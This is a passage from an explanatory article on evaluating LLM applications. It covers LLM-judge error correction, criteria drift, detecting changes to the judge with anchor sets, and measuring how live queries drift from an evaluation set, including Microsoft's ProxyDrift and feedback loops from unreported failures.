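| New queries only | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

When half the traffic is new, quality has fallen by ten points but the dashboard score has fallen by only one, which is no more than the run-to-run noise at Airbnb. The correction barely helps because its inputs are out of date. With the right specificity of 0.50, the formula would return 0.60 for the new queries. If the judge had been too strict on subscription questions, the team would have seen a larger fall than the real one.

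This example is consistent with Lee and colleagues' claim that their estimate stays unbiased under distribution shift, because they mean a shift in which the share of good answers changes but the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not. They note that answer length, style or prompt type could break this assumption. Query shift often changes all of these, so a calibration holds only for the mix of queries on which the team measured it.

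*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's error rates can vary. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions with known answers, and larger models judged their answers. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.64 on Gemma 3's maths answers but 0.18 on its biology answers. On Qwen's answers, it scored 0.67 for maths and 0.53 for biology. A judge that does well on one subject can therefore be nearly useless on another, though the sizes of these differences may not carry over from exam questions to support tickets.

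The same study found that a correction can make a comparison worse. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw scores put it 11.5 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 21.8 points behind. A team makes this mistake if it measures its judge's error rates on the current version of its application and uses them to correct the next version's scores. In maths, the judge's quality differed so little between the models that chance could explain the difference, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 5.7 points behind when the two were almost equally accurate.

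Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately within groups, such as short and long answers, correcting each group and then adding the results. For the shop, the natural groups are query types. This would have prevented the error in the table. However, every group needs its own labels, including enough bad answers to estimate specificity, and a new query type has no labels until somebody notices it.

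Fiedler asks anyone who reports a judge's scores to say whether the scores are raw or corrected, which answers were used to estimate the judge's error rates, and what its sensitivity and specificity were, with intervals. For live traffic, it makes sense to also report the date of the labels and the mix of queries they cover.

### Criteria drift

The shop's judge missed bad answers about subscriptions because its rubric did not cover them. The evidence suggests that people often can't write a complete rubric at the start because their standards change as they read answers, which is called criteria drift.

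Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Who Validates the Validators?* They watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs as good or bad, and picks the automatic checks that best match those grades. The outputs were lists of names that a language model had extracted from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first required every item in the list to be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's outputs they wanted to require only that most items were. One of these two also said, twice, that they had graded an output as bad when they did not think it was, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

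Adding criteria to cover new failures improves a rubric. Relaxing a rule to fit the model's behaviour is more worrying, because the pass rate can then rise even though the answers haven't changed.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time. They argue that the criteria changed in response to the outputs, so new outputs will keep changing them. This is plausible, but the sessions were too short to test it. If they are right, query shift makes a rubric incomplete even when nobody's idea of good service has changed, because new kinds of question lead to failures the rubric doesn't cover.

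Another study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), also found that people added criteria after reading outputs, mostly about formatting and readability. It raises the question of whether their standards had really changed or whether they were reacting to peculiarities of those outputs. This matters because a criterion that fits only last month's answers will not help with next month's, and may fail good answers that are written differently.

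*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) measured how stable expert grades are. Sixty-three researchers rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher saw one idea in both rounds without being told it would return. The two ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 where 1 would be perfect. An individual's rating had to change by more than 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to be distinguishable from ordinary inconsistency.

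The title somewhat overstates the data. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general drift. The weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change detectably. This does not contradict Shankar and colleagues, because the researchers rated eight fixed qualities and could not add others.

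Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an LLM evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones. After subtracting the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea, the difference became −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The apparent improvement may therefore have come from graders becoming more generous, though the interval also includes a modest real gain.

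Whether a refund reply follows the policy is easier to judge than whether a research idea is promising, so a support team's labels are probably steadier than labels on research ideas. The shop can still easily copy the method by slipping a few old conversations into each round of labelling. Any change in those conversations' grades comes from the graders. When the team does change the rubric, hamel.dev advises relabelling the examples it affects. The team then needs to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity again, because the old figures were measured against the old standard.

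### Length, style and the wording of the rubric

Comparing an LLM judge with human evaluators reveals only the errors that the humans don't share. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators graded language models' answers over three rounds. They tended to give credit to dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. An LLM judge with the same preference would agree with these evaluators and appear accurate.

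Adding more judges does not help. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, warns that when models grade models and other models check the grades, a shared preference for fluency over accuracy can grow stronger. Judges may also overlook the fix a user asked for, as the experiments on complaints showed.

A judge that favours long answers may also give higher scores while quality falls if traffic shifts from lookups to multi-step tasks, which usually need longer replies.

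Even a precise rubric does not fully prevent these errors, because judges do not always follow it closely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations, kept the answers the same and reversed the meaning of the grading criterion. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time. The judge did so for 17% of the answers written by one model (Gemma) and 32% of those written by another (LLaMA). Some of these failures may come from badly reversed criteria, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them and the researchers only partly checked them by hand. Even so, the rates are low enough that if the shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14 and edits the rubric to match, the judge may keep passing answers that promise 30 days. The team can check this by running the edited judge on a few old answers that are now wrong.

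### When the judge itself changes

A judge usually runs on another company's model, and that company may update the model without notice. A colleague may also edit the judge's prompt. Either change can move the pass rate even if the application and the queries stay the same.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured two such changes on about 1,500 assistant answers and 1,500 summaries that people had already rated. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised the average score on most criteria by 0.02 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other test kept the same model but changed its prompt, telling it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when torn between two. Most scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on the assistant answers and by 0.10 to 0.23 on the summaries. The query shift in the shop's first example lowered the score by 0.105, so an edit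 to the judge's prompt could be mistaken for a shift of that size or hide one.

Li uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already labelled, to tell whether the judge or the product has changed. The current judge regrades one of these answers after every few live ones. The answers and labels stay the same, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human labels widens or narrows by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed.

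With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five live answers, the method detected the switch of model in all 60 simulated streams of assistant answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. Detection typically took about 500 live answers. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 live answers, the method detected the switch in 4 of 60 streams of each kind.

The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the live scores, which could be mistaken for a decline in the product. After an alarm about the product, Li's method waits for up to 300 more answers to see whether the anchors show that the judge is responsible. With this wait, it identified the right cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 runs on summaries.

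Li also tested what the paper describes as standard practice, running an ordinary significance test on the latest anchor grades each time a new one arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of streams of assistant answers where nothing had changed. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, so one becomes likely over hundreds of tests.

Stored grades can make a silent change harder to interpret. Airbnb stores each grade under the judge's configuration, but a provider's update may not change that configuration. Old answers would then keep the old judge's grades while new answers get the new judge's, and a comparison between versions would mix the two. Regrading the anchors avoids this, as long as the team doesn't reuse stored grades for them.

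Anchors, like the nightly run of the evaluation set, cannot reveal query shift because they use old queries. Their answers are old too, so the shop's judge would grade them exactly as it did in spring, even while passing half of the bad answers about subscriptions. Somebody has to label recent answers to the new questions to discover those mistakes.

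## How live queries move away from an evaluation set, and how the gap is measured

A team needs to know that people are asking new kinds of questions before it can label answers to them. It can find out by comparing live queries with the evaluation set, which doesn't require ratings or grades.

The best evidence on how fast queries change comes from the companies that run large chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts and used a language model to sort them by topic. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), part of the Economic Index series, compared one week of Claude conversations from February 2026 with a sample from the previous November.

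| Product and period | Kind of use | Share at start | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, July 2024 to July 2025 | Writing | 36% | 24% |
| | Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| | Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| | Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 to February 2026 | Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| | Personal use | 35% | 42% |

If an evaluation set had matched ChatGPT's traffic in July 2024, then a year later its share of writing queries would have been one and a half times the share in live traffic, and its share of requests for information just over half the live share. Writing's share of live traffic fell even though the number of writing messages more than tripled, because total messages grew more than fivefold.

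Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, stayed at roughly 29% of ChatGPT use. Anthropic found that almost every task in its February sample had also appeared in an earlier sample, so most of the change was in the shares of familiar tasks. This overlap may partly reflect the method, which matches conversations to a fixed list of occupational tasks, so a new kind of request can be counted as an existing task.

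Queries to the shop's assistant may well change less from month to month than these, and more suddenly when the shop launches something.

### Why the mix changes

The mix of queries can change because new people arrive or because existing users start asking for different things. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. It rose almost identically among people who had signed up by mid-2024, so Chatterji and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to changing use within each group of sign-ups rather than to new users.

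*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found the opposite for Microsoft's Bing Copilot, where the overall trends came from differences between people who started at different times, not from changes in what individuals asked. The results may differ because the products do. The findings are also compatible, because a group's mix of messages can change when its more casual users become more active, even if no individual asks for anything new.

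New users seem to ask for different things than experienced users. Among Claude users who had signed up a year earlier, 38% of conversations were about personal matters, compared with 44% among the newest users. Anthropic can't tell whether people change as they gain experience or whether those who stay were different from the start. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days, although this count is cumulative, so it can only rise. It also reports that more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English.

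If the change comes from new users, a team can look at recent sign-ups separately to get an early view of what a growing part of its traffic will look like.

New features can quickly change the mix of user requests. Requests for images and other media jumped in April 2025, after ChatGPT gained new image-generation abilities, then settled well above their earlier level.

A feature can also move queries to another product. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help became a smaller share of ChatGPT use because programmers moved to coding agents and to applications that call the model directly. Anthropic describes the same move from its chat product to its coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI's public series *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes company accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI notes that the series therefore probably underrepresents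 technical use.

The form of queries may change as the product changes. Anthropic (2026) found in its June report that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session for the same output contained one human prompt. An evaluation set built from chats would be a poor test of such sessions even if it covered the same topics.

Some changes reverse on their own. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to students' winter break. Personal use of Claude is about 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, and recipe requests at 6 p.m. are 2.3 times their average. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A team that compares Tuesday's queries with Saturday's will find a difference that disappears by Monday. Comparing whole weeks is safer, and a shop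 should probably treat the weeks before Christmas separately.

It is harder to show that more capable models change what people ask. The changes described in Anthropic's September 2025 report coincided with better models, new features and a broader group of users, so these causes are hard to separate. In the conversations collected for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), programming was 52% less common with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and health was 33% more common. But GPT-4o came later, so the same people may have started asking different things for other reasons.

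### Distances between category shares

The most direct way to measure a gap is to sort both sets of queries into the same categories and compare the shares. Suppose the shop uses three categories, which are lookups, multi-step tasks and questions about its subscription service:

live traffic P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)

evaluation set O = (0.8, 0.2, 0)

The simplest measure is the share of the evaluation set that would have to change category to match live traffic. Here it is 0.30, because the share of lookups is 0.30 higher in the set than in live traffic.

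Jensen-Shannon distance is a common alternative that gives more weight to categories missing from one side. It compares both sets with their average, M, using a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P, M) = sum over categories of p × log₂(p / m)

Here p and m are a category's shares in P and M. A category with a share of zero in P adds nothing. The distance is then:

Jensen-Shannon distance = √(½ D(P, M) + ½ D(O, M))

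It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for sets with no category in common. For the shop:

M = (0.65, 0.25, 0.10)

D(P, M) = 0.5 log₂(0.5 / 0.65) + 0.3 log₂(0.3 / 0.25) + 0.2 log₂(0.2 / 0.10) ≈ 0.090

D(O, M) = 0.8 log₂(0.8 / 0.65) + 0.2 log₂(0.2 / 0.25) ≈ 0.175

distance = √((0.090 + 0.175) / 2) ≈ 0.36

Comparing P with O directly would not work, because it would mean dividing the live share of subscription questions by zero.

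In the first example of query shift, lookups fell from 80% to 50% of traffic and multi-step tasks rose from 20% to 50%. That shift also moved 30% of traffic, but its Jensen-Shannon distance is only 0.27. The distance is larger for the shift toward subscription questions because the evaluation set has none.

By the same formula, ChatGPT's topics in July 2024 and July 2025 were about 0.21 apart, counting the four topics in the table and practical guidance as separate categories and everything else as one. Claude's split between personal and other use differs by about 0.13 between weekdays and weekends. These comparisons are rough because finer categories can reveal differences that coarser ones hide.

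Small evaluation sets also differ from live traffic by chance. With 25 equally common categories, a random sample of 200 live queries would typically be about 0.15 away from the traffic it came from. That is already the top of the range Commey recommends for an evaluation set, so with a set of this size, a distance of 0.15 is little evidence that live queries have changed.

Another weakness is that someone has to define the categories. If the shop's classifier predates the subscription service and files questions about it under lookups, live traffic will appear to be 70% lookups and 30% multi-step tasks. The distance will be 0.10 instead of 0.36, even though a fifth of customers are asking about something the evaluation set doesn't cover.

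### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings avoid the need for categories. An embedding model turns each query into a long list of numbers, and queries with similar meanings get similar lists. A function called a kernel then gives each pair of queries a similarity score, for example 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for very different ones.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between them:

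MMD² = average similarity of two live queries + average similarity of two evaluation queries − 2 × average similarity of a live query and an evaluation query

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal apart from noise, and the result is about zero. To see how it works, take a crude kernel that gives 1 to two queries of the same type and 0 to any other pair. With the shop's shares:

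within live traffic: 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

within the evaluation set: 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

between them: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.46

MMD² = 0.38 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.14

A real kernel also counts partial similarity between different kinds of questions. If subscription questions have a similarity of 0.5 to lookups, MMD² falls to 0.08, because the evaluation set already contains something like them. The lower value is reasonable as a description of the text, but it can mislead a team that cares about answer quality. "How do I cancel my order?" and "How do I cancel my subscription?" are close in meaning, but the assistant may have the rules for only one of them.

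MMD has no natural scale, so teams usually test whether it is larger than chance would produce. They pool the two sets, shuffle the "live" and "evaluation" labels, recalculate MMD, and repeat perhaps a thousand times. If only two of the thousand shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With enough queries, though, the test will detect even a trivial difference.

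The number also doesn't show what changed. To find out, the team can rank live queries by how much more they resemble other live queries than queries in the evaluation set, then read the highest-ranked ones. For the shop, many of these should be about subscriptions.

A distance is easier to interpret next to a familiar one. Seegmiller and Preum used MAUVE, a related measure that groups embeddings into clusters and compares the share of each sample in each cluster. A score of 1 means no difference. Random samples from the WildChat log scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, and the gap grew with the time between them. Prompts from different places averaged 0.05. The changes over 13 months were therefore large compared with the differences between random samples, but much smaller than those between places such as California and Tokyo. Among the prompts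 the researchers read, later ones tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) applies the same approach to collections of web text that developers use to train language models. Changes within one collection over the years reached roughly half the distance between two different collections. A shop could use the gap between two random samples of last month's queries to show how much difference to expect by chance, and the gap between weekday and weekend queries as an example of a difference it already tolerates.

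### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

The third method is to train a classifier to guess whether a query came from live traffic or the evaluation set. The team takes equal numbers of queries from each, trains the classifier on some of these queries and tests it on the rest. If its accuracy is near 50%, it has found no difference.

If the shop's classifier used only the query type, it would do best by labeling every lookup "evaluation set" and everything else "live". It would correctly label 80% of the evaluation queries and 50% of the live ones, for an overall accuracy of 65%. On 200 test queries, a classifier that guesses at random would usually score between 43% and 57%, so 65% is good evidence of a gap.

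Unlike a fixed kernel, the classifier can learn which differences distinguish the sets. The live queries it classifies with the highest confidence are often the best ones for the team to read first.

The easiest differences for the classifier to learn may be irrelevant. If somebody corrected the spelling or removed customers' names when adding queries to the evaluation set, a good classifier could approach perfect accuracy even if customers still asked the same questions. The team should clean both sets the same way, then check what the classifier relies on. Low accuracy isn't conclusive either, because a better classifier might find a difference this one missed.

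### ProxyDrift at Microsoft

These methods need access to live queries, which developers don't always have. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft deals with this in office software used by hundreds of millions of people. Microsoft's system, ProxyDrift, replaces each query with descriptors that contain none of the user's words.

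The current version has 21 descriptors. An LLM classifier assigns 17 of them, including what the user wants done, the subject, the tone, how tightly the user constrains the answer and what kind of document they expect. The other four come directly from the query and its attachments: length in characters, length in words, language and attached file types. The classifier runs inside the protected production environment, and only the descriptors leave it. Each day, Microsoft counts how often each value occurs and how often each pair of values occurs together.

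#### The alignment score

For each descriptor, ProxyDrift calculates the Jensen-Shannon distance between live traffic and a test set. It then shuffles the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times to find the average distance that chance would produce:

alignment = 1 − (actual distance / average distance after shuffling)

Any negative result becomes zero. A score of 1 means the shares are identical, and 0 means the test set is no closer to live traffic than a random reshuffling of its own shares. The shop's three shares can be arranged in six ways, and their average distance from live traffic is 0.509, so its evaluation set scores 1 − 0.364 / 0.509 = 0.285. Levit and colleagues label scores below a third "bad" and scores of two thirds or above "good".

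With the correction for chance, the score can fall from one month to the next merely because live queries have become more evenly spread. If live traffic is half lookups and half multi-step tasks, swapping the evaluation set's two shares doesn't change its distance from live traffic. The average distance after shuffling then equals the actual distance, so the alignment is zero whether the set is split 80 to 20 or 51 to 49. Comparing several test sets against the same week of traffic is still safe.

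ProxyDrift combines the descriptors' scores into a weighted average. Experts set the weights, so that what users want done counts for more than how formally they write. The system then reduces the weight of any descriptor that mostly repeats information from others. It takes the descriptors in order of importance and variety, and for each one calculates:

discount = 1 − 0.8 × (information shared with earlier descriptors / the descriptor's own information)

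Again, a negative result becomes zero. Mutual information measures the shared information, and entropy measures a descriptor's own information, which is high when its values vary a lot. For example, if a query's length in words shares 90% of its information with its length in characters, the weight for length in words is multiplied by 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the user's intent scored 0.3 and both lengths scored 0.9, with equal starting weights and no other overlap, the plain average would be 0.70 and the discounted one 0.64. The discount counts length only a little more than once, which is reasonable because counting it twice would make a set with the right lengths and the wrong tasks look better than it is.

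#### Writing synthetic queries

Microsoft also uses the descriptors to generate new test queries every week. Drawing each descriptor separately in proportion to its live share, the simplest method, would ignore which descriptors tend to occur together and produce queries that hardly anyone sends, such as a request for a legal document in a casual tone.

ProxyDrift therefore connects the descriptors in a tree, using Chow and Liu's 1968 method. It calculates the mutual information between every pair of descriptors, then chooses the strongest set of links that joins them all without forming a loop. Sampling begins with the descriptor that has the most links. The system draws that descriptor's value from the live shares, then follows the links, drawing each new value from the shares observed alongside the value before it. For example, if the sampled document type is a legal contract and the next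 descriptor is tone, a formal tone would be likely.

Some pairs of values are rare, and their counts can suggest links that don't exist. ProxyDrift corrects for this by multiplying each pair's mutual information by:

N / (N + 5 × number of possible combinations)

where N is the number of records that contain both descriptors. There are 25 values for intent and 21 for subject, which makes 525 combinations, so with 2,625 records the link keeps half of its apparent strength. When too few records support a particular value, the system also moves the shares alongside it toward the overall shares. A language model then writes a query to fit each complete set of sampled descriptors.

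#### What the scores show

For requests to create Excel files, Levit and colleagues compared each of three sets with a week of live traffic from April 2026, using an earlier version of the descriptors.

| Test set | Alignment with live traffic |
|---|---|
| Made by hand | 0.284 |
| Synthetic, each descriptor drawn separately | 0.897 |
| Synthetic, drawn with the tree | 0.917 |

The low score for the hand-made set shows that it didn't match what users ask. Microsoft had put it together over the product's lifetime to check that features worked, not to match live queries. It was probably the right set for finding broken features, but the average score on it shouldn't be used to estimate quality in live use.

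The high scores mainly confirm that the sampling works, because the samplers drew their descriptors from the same live shares that the score compares them with. The tree is used to produce realistic combinations of descriptors, but the score barely tests this because it checks one descriptor at a time. With about 1,000 samples in each synthetic set, the difference of 0.02 between them may well be due to chance.

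Levit and colleagues checked whether queries written from descriptors still fit them. They had a language model write three queries for each of 450 sets of descriptors, then classified the queries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average mismatch was 0.282 with the first version of the descriptors. It fell to 0.158 after they merged values that the classifier confused, split others that were too broad, and rewrote the definitions. Rare emotions such as curiosity were still often classified as neutral.

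#### Whether the old test set inflated quality

An LLM judge scored the files that Microsoft's Excel agent created, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average accuracy was 4.29 on the hand-made set and 3.71 on the synthetic one, while reliability was 3.85 and 3.44 respectively. Across all five criteria, scores were about 0.3 lower on the synthetic set on average, so the other three must have differed much less on average. Levit and colleagues conclude that the usual offline tests systematically inflate scores.

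This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The synthetic set matches live traffic on the chosen descriptors, which don't include difficulty. Two requests for a budget spreadsheet can have the same length, tone and subject even if one needs a simple sum and the other a model of loan repayments. A language model might write harder requests than users do, or requests that refer to data the user never supplied. It might also write easier ones, in which case the old set overstated the agent's performance by even more than the figures indicate. The judge's errors could also differ between the two sets.

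As a control, the language model could write queries that match the hand-made set's descriptors. If the agent scored about 4.29 on them, the mix of queries would probably be the reason for the fall, and if it scored about 3.71, the reason would be something about the synthetic queries. A more direct test would be to run the judge on a sample of real answers inside the production environment, where Microsoft already runs its classifier, and see which of the two test scores is closer to the result.

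Levit and colleagues checked whether the synthetic queries look real, using a version of the classifier test. They gave a language model 100 queries from users who had left feedback and 100 synthetic ones. Without hints, it identified the source of 54%, no better than chance. With a list of typical signs of synthetic text, such as overly polished grammar, it identified 65%. The gain came from the synthetic queries. The model's recognition of these rose from 16% to 39%, while its recognition of human queries stayed at about 91%. The paper's explanation, that the model got better at recognizing human queries, doesn't fit its own figures. The synthetic queries therefore differ detectably in style, and even a query that looks natural can be too hard or too easy.

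The study also relates descriptors to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. However, it gives the share of positive ratings in the same dataset as 70.5% in one place and 27% in another, so those results are weak evidence. Separately, Microsoft's engineers found that the version of a spreadsheet passed to Copilot, the company's AI assistant, left out details such as sorting, filters and merged cells to save space. After they restored these details, accuracy on questions sampled from public spreadsheet benchmarks rose by 17 to 56 points, depending on the feature. In a small check on real complaints, the change resolved 8 of 20.

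### What a distance leaves out

Distances between queries measure how much the queries changed, not whether quality fell. Jensen-Shannon distance is the same in both directions, so it is 0.27 for the earlier shift toward multi-step tasks, which lowered quality, and would also be 0.27 for a return to lookups, which would raise quality.

The measured distance between two sets of prompts can be only loosely related to the harm a shift causes, as in Seegmiller and Preum's experiments. They trained small open models on one set of WildChat prompts, tested them on another, and compared them with the same models trained on data from the tested period, user group or place. Models trained on earlier prompts lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on a different group of users lost about 87% and won 2%, although MAUVE scores indicated a slightly smaller shift between user groups (0.61) than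 over time (0.54). Part of the difference comes from the experiments' design, because in the tests over time both models could learn from the same earlier months. Either shift may also do much less harm to an application that uses a general model not trained on its own users' prompts.

An overall figure can also hide changes within slices. In the shop's earlier example, quality on lookups was 0.95, and quality on multi-step tasks was 0.70 in English and 0.30 in Portuguese. Suppose half of all queries are multi-step tasks and a quarter of each type is in Portuguese. Average quality is then 0.775. Next month, the Portuguese-speaking customers ask only for multi-step tasks, while English speakers ask for correspondingly fewer. Half of all queries are still multi-step and a quarter are still in Portuguese, so the distance for each descriptor is zero. But the share of Portuguese multi-step tasks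 has doubled from 12.5% to 25%, and average quality is:

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.725

The team would have to compare combinations of query type and language to see this. Most of the many combinations have too few queries to estimate their share reliably, so it makes sense to start with those where the team already knows the assistant does badly.

Even within one narrow task, different users may get different results. Anthropic found that conversations by people who had used Claude for at least six months were about five percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. Among people doing the same task, the difference was still about three points. Experienced users may write better prompts, or people who got good results may have been more likely to stay. Either way, an influx of new users could lower the success rate even if the mix of tasks stayed the same.

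Finally, a measured distance can jump because the embedding model changed. Two embedding models generally assign different numbers to the same text. If the shop embedded its evaluation set last year and uses a newer model for live queries, MMD will be large even if the queries are identical. The shop has to embed both sets with the same model. Even then, the new distance isn't comparable with those measured using the old model, because the new model may place the same two queries closer together or further apart.

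An LLM classifier causes the same problem when its model, instructions or categories change. A team that keeps old queries can reclassify them with the new version and measure how much the shares change. Where privacy rules prevent this, as they may in Microsoft's case, the team can run both versions on the same live queries for a week before retiring the old one.

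## Why the loop does not correct itself

The loop can close such gaps without anyone measuring a distance, but only for failures that users notice and report, and only while those users stay. If customers get bad answers about subscriptions, for example, some of them complain, the complaints become test cases, and the evaluation set comes to cover the topic. The product also influences what people ask, and the way teams use their test sets can hide a problem or delay its correction.

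### Failures that nobody reports

If test cases come from complaints, the number of candidates from each kind of query is:

complaints = queries × failure rate × chance that a user reports a failure

Suppose that in one month the shop's assistant mishandles 500 product exchanges and gives 500 customers wrong advice about customs duty. Customers notice a mishandled exchange when the wrong parcel arrives, and 20% of them complain. Few customers can check the customs advice, and only 1% complain. The team receives 100 complaints about exchanges and five about customs, so 95% of its new test cases concern exchanges. It fixes the exchanges and complaints drop sharply, but the customs advice stays as bad as it was. In an earlier example, unhappy users' readiness to press a button distorted the approval rate. Here, the reporting rate determines what the team tests.

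In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat to measure how often users react to failures. The model found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. Typically the user left without explanation, accepted a confident wrong answer, or got a plausible answer to a slightly different question.

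The 79% probably overstates the problem for a product in which people hold longer conversations, because in 63% of the sample the user sent only one message and had no chance to object. Among conversations with several messages, the invisible share was 50%. The labels may also contain errors, since they come from a model. GPT-5.4 agreed with Opus on 94% of a sample of 10,000, but both could have made the same mistakes. Both also worked from lists of signals that models had extracted, and agreement fell to 86% when they read the conversations themselves.

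Some users' failures are much easier to see than others'. For *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had a model rate how skilfully the user worked with the chatbot in about 21,000 WildChat conversations. The most skilled users had a failure in 64% of their conversations and the least skilled in 24%, partly because skilled users attempted harder tasks. Among the most skilled users, 59% of these failures were visible, compared with 12% among the least skilled. Every 100 conversations therefore yield about 38 visible failures for the most skilled users and three for the least skilled, a ratio of 13 to 1, while the ratio for all failures is less than 3 to 1.

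This contrast is partly circular, because the rating model counted pushing back and refining a request as signs of skill, and pushing back also makes a failure visible. Still, a team that collects test cases from visible failures will collect too many from people who push back, whether or not they are skilled. Visibility also varies by subject. In the larger study, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see it break.

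Many teams depend on such signals. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines 20 case studies with a survey of deployed agents, which are applications that carry out tasks in several steps. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Four of the other five built theirs from existing material such as logs, old test cases and support tickets, which exist only because somebody reported a problem.

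Teams can avoid this bias by including random samples in their reviews. Some of the teams that used an LLM judge sent its low-confidence answers to experts and also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones, which can contain failures that the judge missed and the user didn't notice. The hamel.dev guide recommends including some random traces in every batch, because sampling by negative feedback misses whatever users don't report.

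An unreported failure may also not matter to the user. A participant in *Results-Actionability Gap* described test sessions in which the model did something only roughly related to the request, and the user was delighted by what the developers called a bug. Wrong customs advice does matter to the customer, who will eventually get the bill.

### Dissatisfied users leave

Users who get poor answers may stop using the assistant, and their queries then disappear from live traffic. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 users who each ask one question a week. For 700 of them, answer quality is 0.9, and 95% stay from one week to the next. For the other 300, answer quality is 0.5, and 70% stay. Nobody new joins, and the assistant doesn't change.

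| Week | Well-served users | Poorly served users | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 700 | 300 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 665 | 210 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 632 | 147 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 600 | 103 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 570 | 72 | 0.86 |

Average quality rises by almost eight points in four weeks, although nobody gets better answers. The number of good answers per week falls from 780 to 549. Random sampling and perfect grading would still give 0.86, because that is the average quality for the people who remain. If the team refreshes its evaluation set from this traffic, the poorly served users' share of the set will fall from 30% to 11%.

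New users slow this process but don't necessarily stop it. To keep the original mix, 35 well-served and 90 poorly served users would have to join each week, so 72% of newcomers would have to be poorly served. If the same 125 newcomers split 70 to 30, like the original users, the product would eventually have 1,750 well-served users and 125 poorly served ones. The product would have grown and its average quality would be 0.87, even though three in ten newcomers still got bad answers.

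Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied a stronger version of this, in which the developer also retrains the model on data from whoever is left. For each group of users:

users next round = users now × retention rate + new users

A group's retention rate falls as its average loss, a measure of error, rises. In each round, the developer chooses the model with the lowest average loss over all current users.

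In one of their examples, half of the users want the model to output −1 and half want +1, and the loss is the squared distance from what the user wants. The output with the lowest average loss is 0, which serves both groups equally. If slightly more users remain on one side, the best output moves toward them. The other group's loss then rises, more of its members leave, and the best output moves further away from them. With the retention function in the example, any small imbalance grows until the model serves one group at the other's expense.

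Hashimoto and colleagues' closest test with people used a simple autocomplete system. Crowdworkers retyped tweets written in either African-American or Standard-American English and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used 1,000 responses to simulate how user numbers would change, because a live experiment would have cost too much. Retention in the African-American English group was about 0.70 with ordinary training and 0.85 with a method that gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss.

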